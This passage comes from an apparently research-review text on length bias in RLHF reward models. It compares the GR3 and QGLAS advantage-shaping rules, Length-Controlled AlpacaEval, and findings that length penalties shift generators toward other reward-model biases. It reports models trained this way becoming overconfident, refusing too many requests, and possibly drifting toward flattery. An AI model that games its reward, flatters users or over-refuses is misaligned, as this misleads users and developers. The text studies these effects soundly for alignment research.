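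The formula works only for rewards that aren't negative, since shrinking a negative score toward zero would favour the longer answer. For chat training, the researchers therefore subtracted the score of a reference answer from each answer's score and converted the result to a number between 0 and 1.

They chose $\alpha$ in a short trial, taking the largest value at which an answer with the highest reward and average length would almost always still score at or above the group's mean. With $\alpha$ at 1, answers became much shorter but improved less. The chosen value produced the length-controlled results in the previous section, where Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in length.

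Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, point out that rescaling rewards for length can reverse the direction of an update. If the rewards are close together, a modest adjustment can move an answer from above the group's average to below it, or vice versa.

Their alternative, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), first computes each answer's advantage $A$ from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such answers, $L$:

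$$A' = A + k\,h, \qquad h = \frac{1}{c}\,\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{L-\ell}{L},\, 0\right),\, c\right) \ \text{ if } A > 0, \text{ otherwise } h = 0$$

The constant $c$ sets the relative saving in length at which the bonus stops growing. The strength $k$ depends on the rewards in the group. Let $s$ be the gap between the highest reward and the lower quartile, $s_+$ the gap between the highest and lowest rewards among answers with a positive advantage, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Then, with $s_+/s$ capped at 1,

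$$k = \frac{s}{\sigma}\left[b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min})\left(1 - \frac{s_+}{s}\right)\right]$$

Brevity therefore counts for more when the good answers are about equally good, and for less when one is clearly better.

A made-up group of four answers shows how the two rules differ, with $\alpha = 0.33$ for GR3, and $c = 0.5$, $b_{\min} = 0.2$ and $b_{\max} = 0.4$ for QGLAS.

| Reward | Tokens | Advantage from quality alone | With GR3 | With QGLAS |
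|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 600 | 1.39 | −1.30 | 1.39 |
| 0.86 | 400 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.84 | 400 | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.28 |
| 0.80 | 200 | −1.39 | 1.47 | −1.39 |

GR3 would train the generator away from the best answer and towards the worst. The group meets the condition for choosing $\alpha$, but that condition protects a top answer of average length, and the best answer here is longer than that. QGLAS only makes the update for the second answer larger.

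Weng and colleagues found that, in stored groups of real answers, GR3 reversed 11.73% of the advantages when rewards were graded but only 0.30% when the same rewards were converted to pass or fail. They then trained two models with the same Skywork reward model that Li, Lou and colleagues had used. The table gives the average score over three benchmarks and the average length in tokens, at settings that shortened answers by about a third.

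| | Qwen3-4B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.46 (3,792) | 42.95 (6,571) |
| Quality reward alone | 32.04 (4,207) | 60.30 (7,199) |
| GR3 | 29.20 (2,824) | 55.14 (4,780) |
| QGLAS | 32.28 (2,845) | 60.03 (4,904) |

QGLAS kept almost all of the gain in score, while GR3 kept 70% to 75%. GR3's developers reported more favourable results for it, but they used a different training algorithm, different questions and different benchmarks. A version of QGLAS with a fixed bonus also preserved the direction of the updates but lost substantially more quality, so preserving the direction can't be the whole explanation.

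Most of the improvement in the averages came from creative writing and difficult chat questions. GLM's score fell on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Length control did not cause this decline, since training on the quality reward alone lowered the score from 53.0 to 40.1. A rule that preserves the reward model's judgements also preserves its mistakes, and the score with QGLAS was similar, at 39.0.

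### Recalibration during training

The remedies so far set the correction before training or apply the same formula throughout. While developing MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model released in 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax found that correcting a reward in advance often failed. For questions without a checkable answer, it used another language model as the judge. It monitored the length of the generator's answers during training and recalibrated the judge when length rose without a matching improvement in quality.

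This fits the pattern in translation and summarisation, where a reward model became less reliable as the generator moved away from the texts it had learned to score. But someone still has to decide when growth in length is harmful. Answers under GR3 also grew before they shrank, so recalibrating at the first sign of growth could interrupt useful learning. The MiniMax account describes what one team did and doesn't include a controlled comparison of training with and without recalibration.

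### Length-controlled evaluation

If the final test also favours long answers, developers may choose the wordiest model over a better one. AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare a chat model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, had this fault. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues published a correction, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done for summaries. With $P$ for the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

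$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general strength of the two models. The next term is the effect of length. In it, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh makes the effect level off when the difference is very large. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. To get the corrected win rate, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

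Suppose two models are equally strong, but one always writes answers that are one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 0.8. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the raw win rate is 65%, while the corrected rate is 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by telling one GPT-4 model either to be brief or to give as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction raised the rank of some proprietary models with short answers and lowered that of some open models trained on human preferences. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

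Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes is useful evidence, but length also influences the voters. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis in which controlling for length substantially reordered the Chatbot Arena ranking. They also cite a test in which one model's corrected AlpacaEval win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. The regression also can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may lower the score of a model whose longer answers are better.

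### When a length penalty moves the problem elsewhere

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward can lead the generator to exploit another, which they call reward bias substitution. Correcting for length is likely to cause this because length is related to other features of an answer. Expressions of doubt, for example, make an answer longer, and reward models already penalize them. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A length penalty further discourages the generator from using such phrases.

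A simplified calculation shows how a charge on one feature can move another. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible generator multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. Suppose that length and hedging, each measured in standard deviations, are normally distributed in the starting model's answers with a correlation of $\rho$, and that the reward depends on them linearly. A charge of $\lambda$ per standard deviation of length then changes the averages by

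$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = -\frac{\lambda}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{hedging}} = -\rho\,\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

If $\lambda/\beta$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.5, length falls by one standard deviation and hedging falls by half of one, even though the penalty doesn't depend on hedging. If the starting model had a $\rho$ of 0, hedging wouldn't change.

The effect of a correction therefore depends on which generator developers train with it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the generator to another bias or removes useful content. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test answers fixed, and produce each outcome by changing only the starting model. The result holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The usual evidence for a correction, accuracy on a reward-model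 benchmark, comes from a test of this kind.

In their main experiment, the researchers used GRPO and a Skywork reward model to train a Llama chat model with 3 billion parameters. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each version with four random seeds. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer and state how confident it is.

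| | Before training | No charge | Charge of 4 | Charge of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

With the larger length penalty, the model was wrong more often but slightly more confident, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. The penalty would have seemed successful to anyone who checked only length and MMLU scores.

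The experiment is stronger evidence of hidden damage than of substitution. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence comes from the extra mistakes. The accuracy estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model was exploiting the reward model's preference for confidence, or whether it had begun to refuse questions.

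The length penalty had little growth to correct. The software capped answers at 256 tokens during training, and without a penalty the average answer grew by only 12 tokens. A penalty of 8 made answers much shorter than they were originally, while a penalty of 4 kept them close to their original length. The effects of the smaller penalty on accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance.

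Other findings make substitution plausible. An independent audit tested 17 features and found 10 that the same Skywork reward model rewarded but a stronger language model disfavoured, including invented supporting details. In another study, chat models trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, apparently because they refused too many requests. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a preference for brevity could encourage flattery. In their training experiment, however, flattery did not change significantly.

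None of the 30 remedies in their survey has enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five made results worse in at least one setting, including the method of Fein and colleagues, which did so with the Allen AI reward model. Twelve, including ODIN, improved results but were not adequately checked for other biases. The remaining thirteen had no usable measurement of their effect on a generator's quality.

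GR3 and QGLAS are not in the survey. Their developers tested trained generators, which is more informative than testing a reward model on fixed answers, but the main results cover only benchmark scores and length. QGLAS never rewards an answer that the reward model ranks below average, but it could give a bonus to a short, overconfident answer that the reward model already scores highly.

No one has yet shown that any remedy withstands the objection. To show this, developers would have to train at least two different starting models with and without the remedy, then compare the correctness, confidence and flattery of their answers as well as the length. Even a good result would cover only the biases they measured.
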